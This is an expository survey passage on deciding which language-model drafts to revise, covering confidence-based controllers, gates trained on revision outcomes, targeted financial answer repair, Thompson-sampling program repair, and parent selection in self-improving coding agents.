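ART (Ask, Refine, and Trust), an early system by Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2024), used a small model to generate questions about a draft and determine whether to revise it. The system then ranked the revision against the original and kept the higher-ranked version. ART scored 5 points higher than ordinary self-refinement on school mathematics and general reasoning questions.

Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *CoRefine*, replaced the questions with a confidence record. Their system works as follows:

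1. The model writes a solution. For each token, the software takes the 20 most likely options, averages the logarithms of their probabilities and reverses the sign. The result is high when one option has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely.
2. The software compresses this record, which often covers 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, into 16 averages running from the start of the solution to the end.
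3. A small neural network, the controller, reads the 16 numbers and chooses to halt, rethink or try an alternative. It never sees the text.
4. If it halts, the system returns the answer. If it chooses to rethink, the model gets the last part of its reasoning and an instruction to look for errors. If it chooses an alternative, the model must use a completely different method.
5. The new solution goes through the same steps, for at most 20 rounds. On average, the system stops after about 2.7.

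The controller uses the whole record because a high early score can be misleading. Correct solutions ended with higher confidence than wrong ones but started with slightly lower confidence.

Jin and colleagues trained a separate controller for each model. For DeepSeek-8B, they used 12,060 solutions to competition mathematics problems, about two thirds of them correct. They labelled every correct solution "halt". If a wrong solution had led to a correct one in a later round, the label recorded whether the model had kept the same approach or changed it. Many wrong solutions had no later rounds, so Jin and colleagues labelled them using rules about confidence. For instance, they labelled a solution "rethink" if confidence declined steadily and "alternative" if it swung widely.

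The controllers chose the labelled action 83–84% of the time, compared with about 70% for always halting. This accuracy is hard to interpret because a controller can match some labels by learning the confidence rules that produced them. The decision to halt is a better test of the view that current quality is enough, because its label depends only on whether the answer is right.

The main tests used four sets of 30 competition problems and compared CoRefine with majority voting. These are the results for DeepSeek-8B:

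| Problem set | One attempt | Vote of 512 | Vote of 20 | CoRefine | Tokens saved against vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 80% |
| AIME 2025 | 77.4% | 82.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 77% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 78% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 58% |

Jin and colleagues report a 190-fold reduction compared with a vote of 512, but this is a reduction in attempts. The reduction in tokens was between 62-fold and 286-fold for DeepSeek-8B and a larger Qwen model. Much of this reduction was possible without a controller, because a vote of 20 was often as accurate as a vote of 512. CoRefine used 32% to 95% fewer tokens than a vote of 20 across all three models tested. Its accuracy was higher in five of the 12 comparisons, lower in five and equal in two. Most differences were small, and a single problem changes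 accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

CoRefine saves a lot of computation, usually with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear how much of this comes from choosing the right drafts to revise. The main comparisons are with voting, so they don't show whether the controller does better than revising the same number of drafts at random.

Jin and colleagues also tested how reliable the decision to halt is, using a version of CoRefine that explores several solutions at once. The controller chose to halt for at least half of the solutions on 94 of the 120 problems, and the final answer was right on 87 of those 94 (92.6%). That is modestly above this version's average accuracy of about 88% across all the problems. Some of the 120 problems also seem to have supplied training data, which may inflate the result.

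### Predicting a judge's grade

Confidence in a single correct answer is of little use for an essay or an explanation. A model could instead predict how a judge would grade its work. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, whether a Llama model acting as judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, university subjects and scientific programming.

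Without help, small models typically did no better than guessing, and some did worse. Reasoning models were often better, though results varied widely between subjects. Ashley and colleagues gave each model a report card with its most common grade in each subject. This raised the smallest Llama model's prediction accuracy by an average of 55 percentage points, a much larger Llama model's by 37, and the largest reasoning model's by only 8. Training small models on their past grades also improved accuracy, by an average of 52 points for the smallest Llama model but only 7 for one with eight billion parameters.

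These results show that a model can learn which kinds of question it tends to do well on, but they are weaker evidence that it can judge a particular piece of work. A model that nearly always gets "bad" in competition mathematics can predict its grades accurately by recognising the subject and repeating "bad". Ashley and colleagues note that training worked best for small models, whose grades varied least. The model's forecasts could help a system decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but they would not help it choose among eight drafts of the same answer, because each forecast is made before any draft exists and would be the same for all eight.

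### Needing more work and gaining from revision

In the business-brief experiment by Ling and colleagues, finance professionals rated the briefs and said how much more work their preferred version needed, from none to significant changes. They tended to say that briefs they rated lower needed more work (rank correlation −0.33 over 500 evaluations). Ling and colleagues conclude that systems should revise only when estimated quality falls below a usable level.

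The correlation is modest, perhaps partly because the experts answered the second question only about the version they liked best. A more basic problem is that the experts described how far a brief was from being good enough, but nobody revised those briefs to see how much they improved.

How much work a brief needs can differ from how much a particular reviser can improve it. One brief may need a sales figure that the company has never published, which no reviser can supply. Another may need only headings and a summary table. Ling and colleagues note that such formatting takes a person a long time, while a language model can do it almost at once.

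The two methods of revision, one based on experts' comments and the other on votes, improved different briefs. In one case, the method based on votes cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the method based on comments kept much of the irrelevant material. For briefs on technology, the average rating rose from 5.2 to 7.2 with comments but only to 6.0 with votes. For briefs on industry trends, it rose from 6.0 to 6.1 with comments and to 7.8 with votes. Each of these averages comes from ten or fewer evaluations, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, they illustrate how a draft of a given quality can improve by different amounts depending on how it is revised.

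### What confidence leaves out

The main objection to relying on current quality is that confidence indicates which drafts have room to improve, but not how much revision will improve them. Suppose one draft has a 20% chance of being right because the model misread the question. The model will probably misread it again, so revision raises the chance only to 25%. Another draft has a 60% chance because of a doubtful calculation, which the reviser can check by running a program, so revision raises the chance to 95%. A system that revises the draft with the lowest confidence gains 5 percentage points instead of 35.

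Jin and colleagues found a case in which confidence was misleading. They gave models biology questions with "insufficient information" as an extra option. The larger Qwen model chose it so often that its accuracy under voting fell from 38.5% to about 3%. The models were more confident when they refused to answer than when they answered correctly, so discarding low-confidence answers helped little. CoRefine raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 16.3%, probably in large part because its revision prompts removed the extra option. Some of the refusals were easy to repair with the right instruction, even though their high confidence made them look least in need of revision.

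Supporters of the view can reply that a forecast of gain is useful only if it is accurate. To train a predictor, developers have to revise many drafts and record the results, and they may have to start again when they change the reviser or its instructions. The predictor may also overfit its training examples, as happened in one of the cascade experiments. If the results of revision are mostly unpredictable, then even after this extra work the system has to rely on its confidence in the current drafts.

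This reply still requires models to recognise their wrong drafts, which they often fail to do. It also depends on how much revision gains vary among drafts with the same confidence, and whether anything observable before revision explains the variation. Researchers can test this by training two predictors on the same drafts, one for correctness and one for improvement under revision, and comparing which drafts each selects.

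## The view that gain should be predicted directly

Other researchers think a system should predict the effect of revision directly. They argue that this effect depends on the question, the draft, the evidence and the reviser together, so a predictor should learn from what revision did to earlier drafts as well as from which of those drafts were right.

Two cases from the Wikipedia experiment by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues illustrate the argument. One question asked who wrote the song "Going to Kansas City". The draft wrongly named Charlie Christian, the top passage credited Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, and the revision named them instead. Another question asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship. The draft correctly said 1947, but the passages were about the teams of 2015 to 2018, and the revision changed the answer to 2015.

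Even if the model's uncertainty had been the same for both drafts, anyone who looked at the passages could have seen that only the first set answered the question.

Training such a predictor is relatively easy because a language model can revise every draft in a training set, and a judge can then grade both versions. In a medical trial, by contrast, each patient usually gets either the treatment or the placebo, so nobody sees how that patient would have done on the other. Each draft gets a label of +1 if the revision repairs it, −1 if the revision harms it, or 0 if there is no change. In use, the predictor has all the information the reviser will have, but must make its prediction before the revision exists.

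### Training a gate on the results of revision

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues built their gate as follows:

1. As described earlier, a small Llama model answers a question from memory and then revises the draft using five Wikipedia passages. Its instruction is to keep the draft unless the passages clearly support a different answer.
2. A larger Llama model grades the draft and the revision against a list of accepted answers.
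3. A copy of the small model, trained on about 135,000 of these results, reads the question, draft and passages. It estimates the probabilities of a repair, a harm and no change.
4. The gate subtracts the probability of harm from the probability of repair and allows the revision if the result is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using about 15,000 other examples.

They tested the gate on 25,870 new questions and generated a revision for every one, so they could also calculate the oracle's score. They searched for passages in three ways: by meaning, by keywords, and by keywords with a second model reordering the results. The drafts alone were right 47.4% of the time.

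| Search method | Repairs | Harms | Accuracy if all revised | Accuracy with gate | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 9.3% | 3.1% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 41% |
| Keywords | 10.6% | 3.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 40% |
| Keywords, reordered | 13.4% | 3.1% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 36% |

The gate allowed 94% to 96% of the repairs, but it also let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. Better search did not solve this problem. Reordering the passages produced the most repairs but hardly changed the share of harms.

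The gate sent between 30% and 74% of drafts for revision, depending on the training run, but accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can stay steady because the reviser often returns the draft unchanged, in which case the user gets the same answer either way. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 49% of first revisions in mathematics reproduced the draft exactly. Their system stops revising a draft once a revision leaves it unchanged, rather than forecasting gain. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues chose their gate's threshold for accuracy alone, so a developer who wants a gate to save computation would also have to account for the computation used by revisions that change nothing.

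The results also depend on the model. Compared with always revising, the gate raised accuracy by 1.10 to 1.33 percentage points with Llama and by 1.24 to 2.74 with OLMo 3 7B. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it raised accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.19 points, and by even less when a second AI judge graded the same answers. GPT-OSS-20B harmed only 1.2% to 1.6% of all drafts, so the gate had less damage to prevent. If better revisers rarely break correct answers, predicting gain will matter more for saving computation than for accuracy.

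AI judges graded all these answers, so a person also graded 480 pairs without knowing which answers were drafts. Among the pairs where both the person and the main judge reached a verdict, they agreed 94.5% of the time on whether revision had repaired, harmed or not affected the answer. This agreement supports the overall repair and harm rates, but one person's grades cannot confirm differences of a fraction of a point between gates.

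### How much does it add to predicting correctness?

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained a second gate to predict only whether the draft was correct, which provides the comparison needed to address the dispute with the first view. It used the same model, inputs and amount of training, and it revised a draft when the probability of correctness fell below a threshold.

| Search method | Added by correctness gate | Further gain from predicting the effect of revision |
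|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.58 points | 0.68 points |
| Keywords | 1.11 points | 0.23 points |
| Keywords, reordered | 0.76 points | 0.33 points |

Predicting correctness therefore produced roughly half to four fifths of the improvement over always revising. Predicting the effect of revision added 0.23 to 0.68 points. Only the largest of these differences was statistically significant across the three training runs, though with three runs only fairly consistent differences can reach significance.

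In semantic search, where the difference was largest, the correctness gate sent 58% of drafts for revision and let through 74% of the harmful revisions, compared with 39% and 46% for the gate trained on revision results.

The case for predicting gain is stronger when the system can revise only a small share of drafts. The researchers compared the two gates at equal revision rates, from almost no drafts to all of them. The gate trained on revision results had a larger area under the accuracy curve in all nine training runs. Its biggest lead in each run was between 1.4 and 3.1 points, usually at a low revision rate. This fits the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, in which a forecast of gain improved accuracy only when the system could not revise every wrong draft.

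The exact form of the forecast seems to matter less than training on revision results. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to estimate how likely the draft was to be right and how likely the revision was to be right. Choosing the version with the higher estimate was slightly better than predicting repair, harm or no change, by an average of 0.13 points. This method is close to the cascade rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, which compares the first and second models' chances of being right.

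The simplest measure of confidence, the True/False method described earlier, was almost useless when applied to the untrained Llama model. A gate based on it revised 85% to 93% of drafts and gained only 0.03 to 0.09 points over always revising. This was the study's closest equivalent to asking a model to judge its own work, and it performed far worse than a gate trained to predict correctness. The comparison is not entirely fair to the untrained model, which did not see the passages.

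Results from mathematics are more favourable to the first view. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a gate trained only to predict whether an answer is correct. It reads the internal activity of a fixed model at the point where the final answer appears. Its training data came from 16 solutions by a small Qwen model to each of 1,197 problems. When the researchers replaced the gate's decisions with the true labels, so that the system revised all the wrong answers and no others, results on six benchmarks improved only slightly.

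The two sets of results are compatible because a system that can identify and revise every wrong answer gains no accuracy from also forecasting how much each draft will improve. Predicting gain is most useful when only some drafts can be revised or when it is hard to tell which drafts are wrong.

### What the predictor needs to see

To find out where the gate's information came from, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained it again with parts of its input missing.

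| What the gate could read | Improvement over always revising |
|---|---|
| Question, draft and passages | 1.10 to 1.33 points |
| Question and passages | 0.56 to 0.69 points |
| Question, draft and passages for another question | 0.18 to 0.25 points |
| Question and draft, with the passages masked | 0.18 to 0.23 points |

The gate lost most of its benefit without access to the right passages, and about half without the draft. A gate given only the question did no better than always revising. These results support the claim that gain depends on how the question, draft and evidence fit together.

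The pattern of harms fits this explanation. When none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, revision made 16.5% to 21.1% of correct drafts wrong, depending on the search method. When at least three passages contained one, that figure was only 2% to 3%. One question was who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*. The draft correctly named Sacha Gervasi, but the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the reviser changed the answer to William Wisher Jr. The gate has no access to the accepted answer when it decides, but it can learn to detect that the passages are about a different film.

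The researchers also trained simpler classifiers on the internal activity of the unmodified Llama model as it read the full prompt. The best of them closed only 13.5% of the oracle gap, while the fine-tuned model in the same set of runs closed 32% to 41%. A model may therefore process everything needed to predict the gain without making that prediction available to a simple classifier. The researchers did not try simply asking the model to predict the gain, so these results don't show how well it would do.

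### A fresh answer can be a better alternative

The comparisons so far are between a draft and its revision, but a system has other options, such as having the model write a fresh answer from the question and passages without seeing the draft. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested this option. They trained a predictor to estimate how likely the draft, the revision and the fresh answer were to be correct, before the model wrote the last two. They then restricted the predictor to different pairs of options.

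| Search method | Always revise | Always write a fresh answer | Choose draft or revision | Choose draft or fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 53.7% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Keywords | 54.6% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Keywords, reordered | 57.8% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 61.1% |

Fresh answers were less accurate than revisions on average, but a system that chose between the draft and a fresh answer was about two points more accurate than one that chose between the draft and its revision. This happened because fresh answers were correct on more of the questions the draft got wrong.

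Suppose the drafts are right on five of ten questions. Revision keeps those five right and corrects one more, for a score of six. Fresh answers are right on five, but three of these are questions the drafts got wrong. A perfect selector would score six when choosing between drafts and revisions, and eight when choosing between drafts and fresh answers.

The trained selector, which chose between the draft and a fresh answer, scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the oracle that chose between the draft and its revision. The lead shrank to between 0.06 and 0.17 points under the second judge, and it disappeared when the researchers gave the reviser a more neutral instruction. Still, in this experiment, choosing imperfectly between a draft and a fresh answer worked about as well as choosing perfectly between a draft and its revision.

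Offering revision as a third option did not improve average accuracy, which changed by between −0.15 and 0.00 points. Revision gave the only correct answer to between 181 and 323 of the 25,870 questions, and the predictor identified at most a quarter of these. It also sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong revision. With OLMo, fresh answers were better by an even larger margin of 4.0 to 4.6 points.

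These findings expose a weakness in predicting gain, which only compares revising a draft with leaving it alone. A system with a limited budget has to compare revision with the best other use of the same computation. A draft with a high expected gain can still be a poor choice for revision if starting again would be better.

The result may not apply to every kind of work. The answers in this experiment were usually a name, a date or a short phrase, so a fresh attempt lost little by ignoring the draft. Starting over on a long program with one faulty line would lose much more useful work.

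### Limiting the revision as well as choosing the draft

Longer answers are also harder to revise, because one revision can correct one fact and damage another. Guo and colleagues designed Calibrated Answer Repair, a system for financial questions that need longer answers. They divide each complete answer into requirements, the facts it must state correctly. Recovery is the share of missing or wrong requirements that the system fixes, and damage is the share of correct ones that it spoils.

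The system has four stages:

- **Probe.** The model examines the question, evidence and draft without changing anything. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of five kinds of error: omissions, values attached to the wrong company or period, unsupported claims, faulty calculations, and misread comparisons or trends.
- **Gate.** A simple regression combines these verdicts with features such as the length of the draft to estimate the share of requirements that are missing or wrong. The system returns the draft unchanged if this share is below the break-even threshold.
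- **Targeted check.** The system looks at the errors in drafts for 50 similar questions from its trial data. It picks a check that is likely to catch such errors and points the model to the relevant passage or sentence.
- **Limited edit.** The model may add up to 80 tokens, or replace at most two pieces of text that make up no more than a fifth of the draft.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, a draft reports net sales of $3,987.2 million for 2024, but the income statement shows that figure for 2023. When a generic check asks the model to verify the draft and revise it if necessary, the model finds the number in the statement and doesn't correct the mistake. A check aimed at the reporting period would have the model compare the number with the correct column.

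In another example, the draft correctly says that spending rose by 12.4%, from $1,142 million to $1,284 million. The generic check mistakenly divides the increase by the later figure and changes the answer to 11.1%. Calibrated Answer Repair blocks this change and returns the original draft.

The gate only partly predicts gain. It estimates how much of the draft is wrong, then applies the same average recovery and damage rates to every draft from the same model and test. If it had to rank several drafts, it would rank them by current quality alone. The choice of edit comes closer to predicting gain because it uses separate recovery and damage rates for different checks and edits. The system also cancels the revision if no permitted edit has a positive expected gain.

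Guo and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of financial questions. On average, Calibrated Answer Repair recovered 14.6% of missing or wrong requirements and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, while the generic check recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. Calibrated Answer Repair also produced more accurate final answers than the generic check in all nine combinations of model and question set. It used 56% more tokens, partly because the probe runs on every draft.

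These averages don't show how much the gate contributed, because closing the gate and limiting edits to a few words both prevent damage. RARR, an earlier method that also makes small, targeted edits but lacks this gate, recovered 13.8% and damaged 2.4% in the same tests. Those results are almost as good as Calibrated Answer Repair's, although RARR used 54% more tokens.

Guo and colleagues removed one component at a time in two of the nine combinations. On FinRank, with a Qwen model, the full system answered 35.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the gate and to 27.4% without the limit on edits. This test had only 135 questions, so the gate made a difference of seven answers. On FinQA, with a Mistral model and 1,147 test questions, removing the gate lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and removing the edit limit lowered it by 4.0. The gate appears to help, but limiting the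 edit helped more in both tests.

When Guo and colleagues repaired every draft in their trial data, the recovery rate averaged about 11% across the three question sets. With the gate, the recovery rate on the test questions was 14.6%. A gate can only cancel repairs, so it cannot have raised the rate by itself. Some other difference between the trial and test runs must explain the increase, which is another reason not to credit the gate with the whole improvement.

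### Gates for revision without new evidence

The gates described so far had access to passages or financial documents. A gate has less information when a model revises without new evidence. Tianzhu Zhang studied this situation in 29 open-weight models, across 82 combinations of model and test. The tests were yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about whether correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause).

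Revising every answer reduced accuracy in 20 of the 28 combinations for BoolQ, 10 of 28 for GSM8K and 9 of 26 for Corr2Cause. The following examples show how repairs and harms combined:

| Model and test | Repairs | Harms | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
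| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one broke a much larger share of its correct ones, nearly one in five. It still gained far more from revision because few of its drafts were correct. A good gate could have prevented many of the broken answers.

Zhang trained gates to predict which revisions would help and which would do harm. They did not read the answers as a language model would. They used measurements taken from the first response, such as token probabilities, length and whether the final answer was in the required format. Their results varied widely:

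| Model and test | Drafts | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 8.5 points, while revising only when the gate allowed it raised the score by 5.2. The gate allowed 276 revisions that repaired an answer and only 106 that harmed one. For the small Llama model, nearly all the improvement came from revision, and the gate added just 0.6 points.

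The gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B missed a gain of more than 27 points. Its accuracy was exactly that of the original drafts, as if it had never allowed a revision. The fault probably lay in how the gate was trained or how its threshold was set, since even a gate that could not tell drafts apart could have learned to revise all of them. The result therefore does not show that the effect of revision was unpredictable.

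Among the combinations with a working gate, the gate beat both always revising and never revising in 19 of 25 on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Many of these wins were by a fraction of a point. Gates were most useful on BoolQ, where revision usually lowered accuracy.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory and warns that the saved records do not link every result to the settings that produced it, or show that the training and test questions were separate. The reported gains could therefore be too high. Zhang checked the drafts and revisions question by question for only two models, both on GSM8K. For one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first attempts reached the token limit before the model had finished reasoning.

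The study counts a missing answer as wrong, so a second attempt that only puts the answer in the right format can count as a repair. The small Llama model's starting score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, so some of its 381 repairs may have been format fixes.

The study also shows that the effect of revision depends on the instruction. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ drafts with five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five reduced average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check reduced it least. Stronger encouragement to change answers added more harms than repairs. The gain can also depend partly on what a critique finds. The revision prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors.

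A predictor trained with one instruction may therefore be wrong about another. The best instruction can also depend on whether there is a gate. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues replaced their cautious revision instruction with the neutral one, the average revision became slightly less accurate, but the oracle's score rose by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The neutral instruction produced more harms but also some repairs that the cautious one missed, so it could be the better choice with a good enough gate.

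### One draft per question

Every gate in these studies depends on graded examples and decides whether to revise a single draft for each question. None of the studies tests whether an untrained model can rank several of its own drafts by how much revision would improve them. The closest work either ranks drafts by something else or predicts a different kind of gain.

In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) use an untrained model that chooses among its own drafts. The model writes three to five solutions, checks each against a list of criteria and ranks them by current quality. If none scores well enough, or too many checks are inconclusive, it repairs the best two and writes a new solution with a different approach. It then chooses among the solution it first ranked highest and the new versions.

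The experiment used two models and eight benchmarks. The method was more accurate than choosing among the original solutions in nine of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, equally accurate in four and less accurate in three. However, the model never repairs the lower-ranked solutions, so the experiment cannot show whether one of them would have improved more.

Micah Zhang's research-idea experiment, described earlier, comes closer to predicting gain directly because it is designed to find weak drafts that seem recoverable. However, its ranking formula gives a three-point difference in quality as much weight as a fatal flaw, so the score largely measures weakness.

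In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model forecasts the gain from a proposed experiment, not from revising one of several drafts.

A developer could apply a trained gate to eight drafts of the same answer and revise the one with the highest predicted gain, but this would probably work less well than the published results suggest. The gate built by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues kept about half of its benefit when the draft was removed from its input, because it could still detect whether the retrieved passages answered the question. That helps a system decide which questions need a revised answer. But eight drafts of one answer share the same question and, if the search uses only the question, the same passages. The gate would have to rank them using only the drafts' text, and nobody has tested how well it can do that.

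## The view that a draft's promise shows only when it is revised

A third group of researchers doubts that a model can reliably predict from a draft alone how much revision will improve it. Two programs can each fail four of ten tests, one because of a single wrong line and the other because its whole approach is mistaken. If the model could tell which was which, it might not have made the mistakes. A few attempts at revision would show which program is easier to fix. These researchers therefore want the model to start revising several drafts, then shift its budget towards the ones that improve.

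A single revision is weak evidence of a draft's promise, however, because the same draft can produce a good revision one time and a bad one the next. Deciding how many times to revise each draft is an example of what mathematicians call a bandit problem. A system may lose the best draft if it gives up too early, but it wastes most of its budget if it keeps revising every draft.

### The bandit problem

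The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler has a limited number of coins and faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each machine is an arm, and playing it is a pull. Exploitation means pulling the arm with the best record so far, and exploration means pulling a less familiar arm to learn more about it.

Suppose machine 1 has paid out three times in five pulls, and machine 2 has failed on its only pull. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record will stay with machine 1 for a long time, even though one failure is very little evidence about machine 2.

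Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933, deals with this by keeping a range of plausible payout rates for each machine. It usually describes the range with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has an average of a / (a + b) and narrows as a and b grow. Every machine starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each payout adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Machine 1 is now at Beta(4, 3), with an average of 57%, and machine 2 is at Beta(1, 2), with an average of 33%.

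Before each pull, the gambler draws one random number from each machine's distribution and plays the machine with the higher number. Here, machine 2 gets the higher number about 21% of the time, which is also the probability, given the record so far, that it is the better machine. If machine 2 keeps failing, its distribution shifts down and the gambler plays it less often.

### REx

*Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies Thompson sampling to revising programs. Its method, REx (short for "refine, explore, exploit"), treats each program as an arm and each revision of it as a pull. The reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Unlike pulling a slot machine's arm, revising a program also adds a new arm, because the revision can itself be revised.

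REx does not start every program at Beta(1, 1). It assumes that a program that passes more tests is probably closer to a solution. If h is the share of tests passed, N is the number of failed revisions and C is a constant, the distribution for a program is:

Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

Its average is (1 + C × h) / (2 + C + N). The paper prints 2C instead of C in this second formula, but that does not follow from the first. A larger C gives the test score more weight relative to failed revisions. Tang and colleagues found that C = 20 worked well on difficult problems.

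Suppose a model has written programs P, Q and R, which pass eight, six and two of ten tests. With C at 20, the first two rounds might go like this:

| Round | Program | Tests passed | Failed revisions | Distribution | Average | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 8 | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 77% | **0.74** |
| 1 | Q | 6 | 0 | Beta(13, 9) | 59% | 0.62 |
| 1 | R | 2 | 0 | Beta(5, 17) | 23% | 0.25 |
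| 2 | P | 8 | 1 | Beta(17, 6) | 74% | 0.66 |
| 2 | Q | 6 | 0 | Beta(13, 9) | 59% | **0.71** |
| 2 | R | 2 | 0 | Beta(5, 17) | 23% | 0.20 |
| 2 | P2 | 7 | 0 | Beta(15, 7) | 68% | 0.69 |

In round 1, P has the highest draw, so the system revises it. The revision, P2, passes only seven tests and joins the list, and P's average falls from 77% to 74%. In round 2, Q has the highest draw, although its average is lower than P's. Its revision, Q2, passes nine tests and joins the list at Beta(19, 3), with an average of 86%. Q2 is now the draft most likely to be revised in round 3. The search ends when a revision passes all ten tests.

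REx can also write a new program from scratch, an option the example leaves out. It treats this as revising an empty program. The option starts at Beta(1, 1) and, like any other, becomes less likely to be chosen after each failed attempt.

REx learns slowly from failure at this setting. P would need seven failed revisions before its average fell below Q's original 59%, whereas with C at 5 it would need two. REx therefore starts close to the first view, which judges a draft by its current quality, and the results of revision outweigh the test score only gradually. It also records only whether each revision is a complete solution. If a revision of R passed nine tests instead of two, R would still get a failure, though the improvement would show up in the new program's score.

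### What REx saved

Tang and colleagues compared REx with three simpler strategies, mainly using GPT-4. The greedy strategy always revises the program that passes the most tests. Breadth-first search revises every program at one level before moving to the next. Fixed-width search writes a set number of programs and revises each line of descent in turn.

REx's main benefit was that it needed fewer model calls. To solve the same problems, the best alternative needed about twice as many calls as REx on the hardest set of competition programming problems, two to five times as many on a set of 38 software verification tasks, and 1.1 to 1.6 times as many on visual puzzles. With a large budget, REx usually solved only modestly more problems than the other methods.

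REx had no advantage on easy problems. In a ranking of all methods and settings, one version of the greedy strategy came first on both the introductory and the intermediate programming problems, while REx with C set to 20 came eleventh on the introductory problems and fourth on the intermediate ones. This makes sense if most promising programs need only one or two revisions, so that exploration adds little. REx was more dependable across different kinds of problem. Fixed-width search did nearly as well as REx on the hardest programming problems but came last on the verification tasks.

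Tang and colleagues note that REx uses only the share of tests passed and ignores other information, such as the program's text. They suggest giving the bandit more information, and they think better models will help more with the hardest problems than better search will.

Later systems use the method in other ways. *TGPR* (2025) uses Thompson sampling to choose which programs to revise during a model's training, so that the trained model can debug without a search. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), an agent that keeps hitting the same error returns to where the error first appeared and uses Thompson sampling to pick another branch. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) uses a bandit to choose the next revision instruction based on the text's current state.

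All these methods need a way to score the result of each trial. Tests can check a program with little compute, but an essay needs a judge, and the judge's mistakes would misdirect the search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The same choice matters more for self-improving agents, because each new version can become the parent of many others. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its working versions in an archive and more often selects parents with high scores and few children.

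The archive matters because a change that lowers an agent's score can still lead to a better agent later. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that it always modified its latest working agent. It did worse because one bad change made later progress harder. That comparison supports keeping old versions but doesn't show which ones to modify.

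The parent rule counts an agent's working children but ignores their scores, so an agent with five excellent children gets the same penalty as one with five poor ones. Zhang and colleagues base the rule on the stated assumption that an agent that performs better on coding tests is also better at modifying itself, because modifying an agent is a coding task.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

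In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (first released in October 2025 and later published at ICLR), Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score was an unreliable guide to how well its descendants did, and built a system that uses the descendants' results instead.

The system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the budget runs out, assuming the system modifies that agent next. In symbols, where U is an agent's true success rate:

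CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over every a′ in the final clade of a

Nobody can observe this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests it has already run:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent X passes six of ten tests and its two children pass three of ten each, so its clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent Y passes four of ten, but its two children pass seven of ten each, so its clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour X as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Y.

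The estimate averages past results, but it stands in for the best future result. A clade with one agent at 80% and three at 20% averages 35% if each agent takes the same number of tests, so it ranks below a clade in which all four score 40%. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the more successful agents more often. If the 80% agent takes 30 tests and the others take five each, the first clade's estimate rises to 60%.

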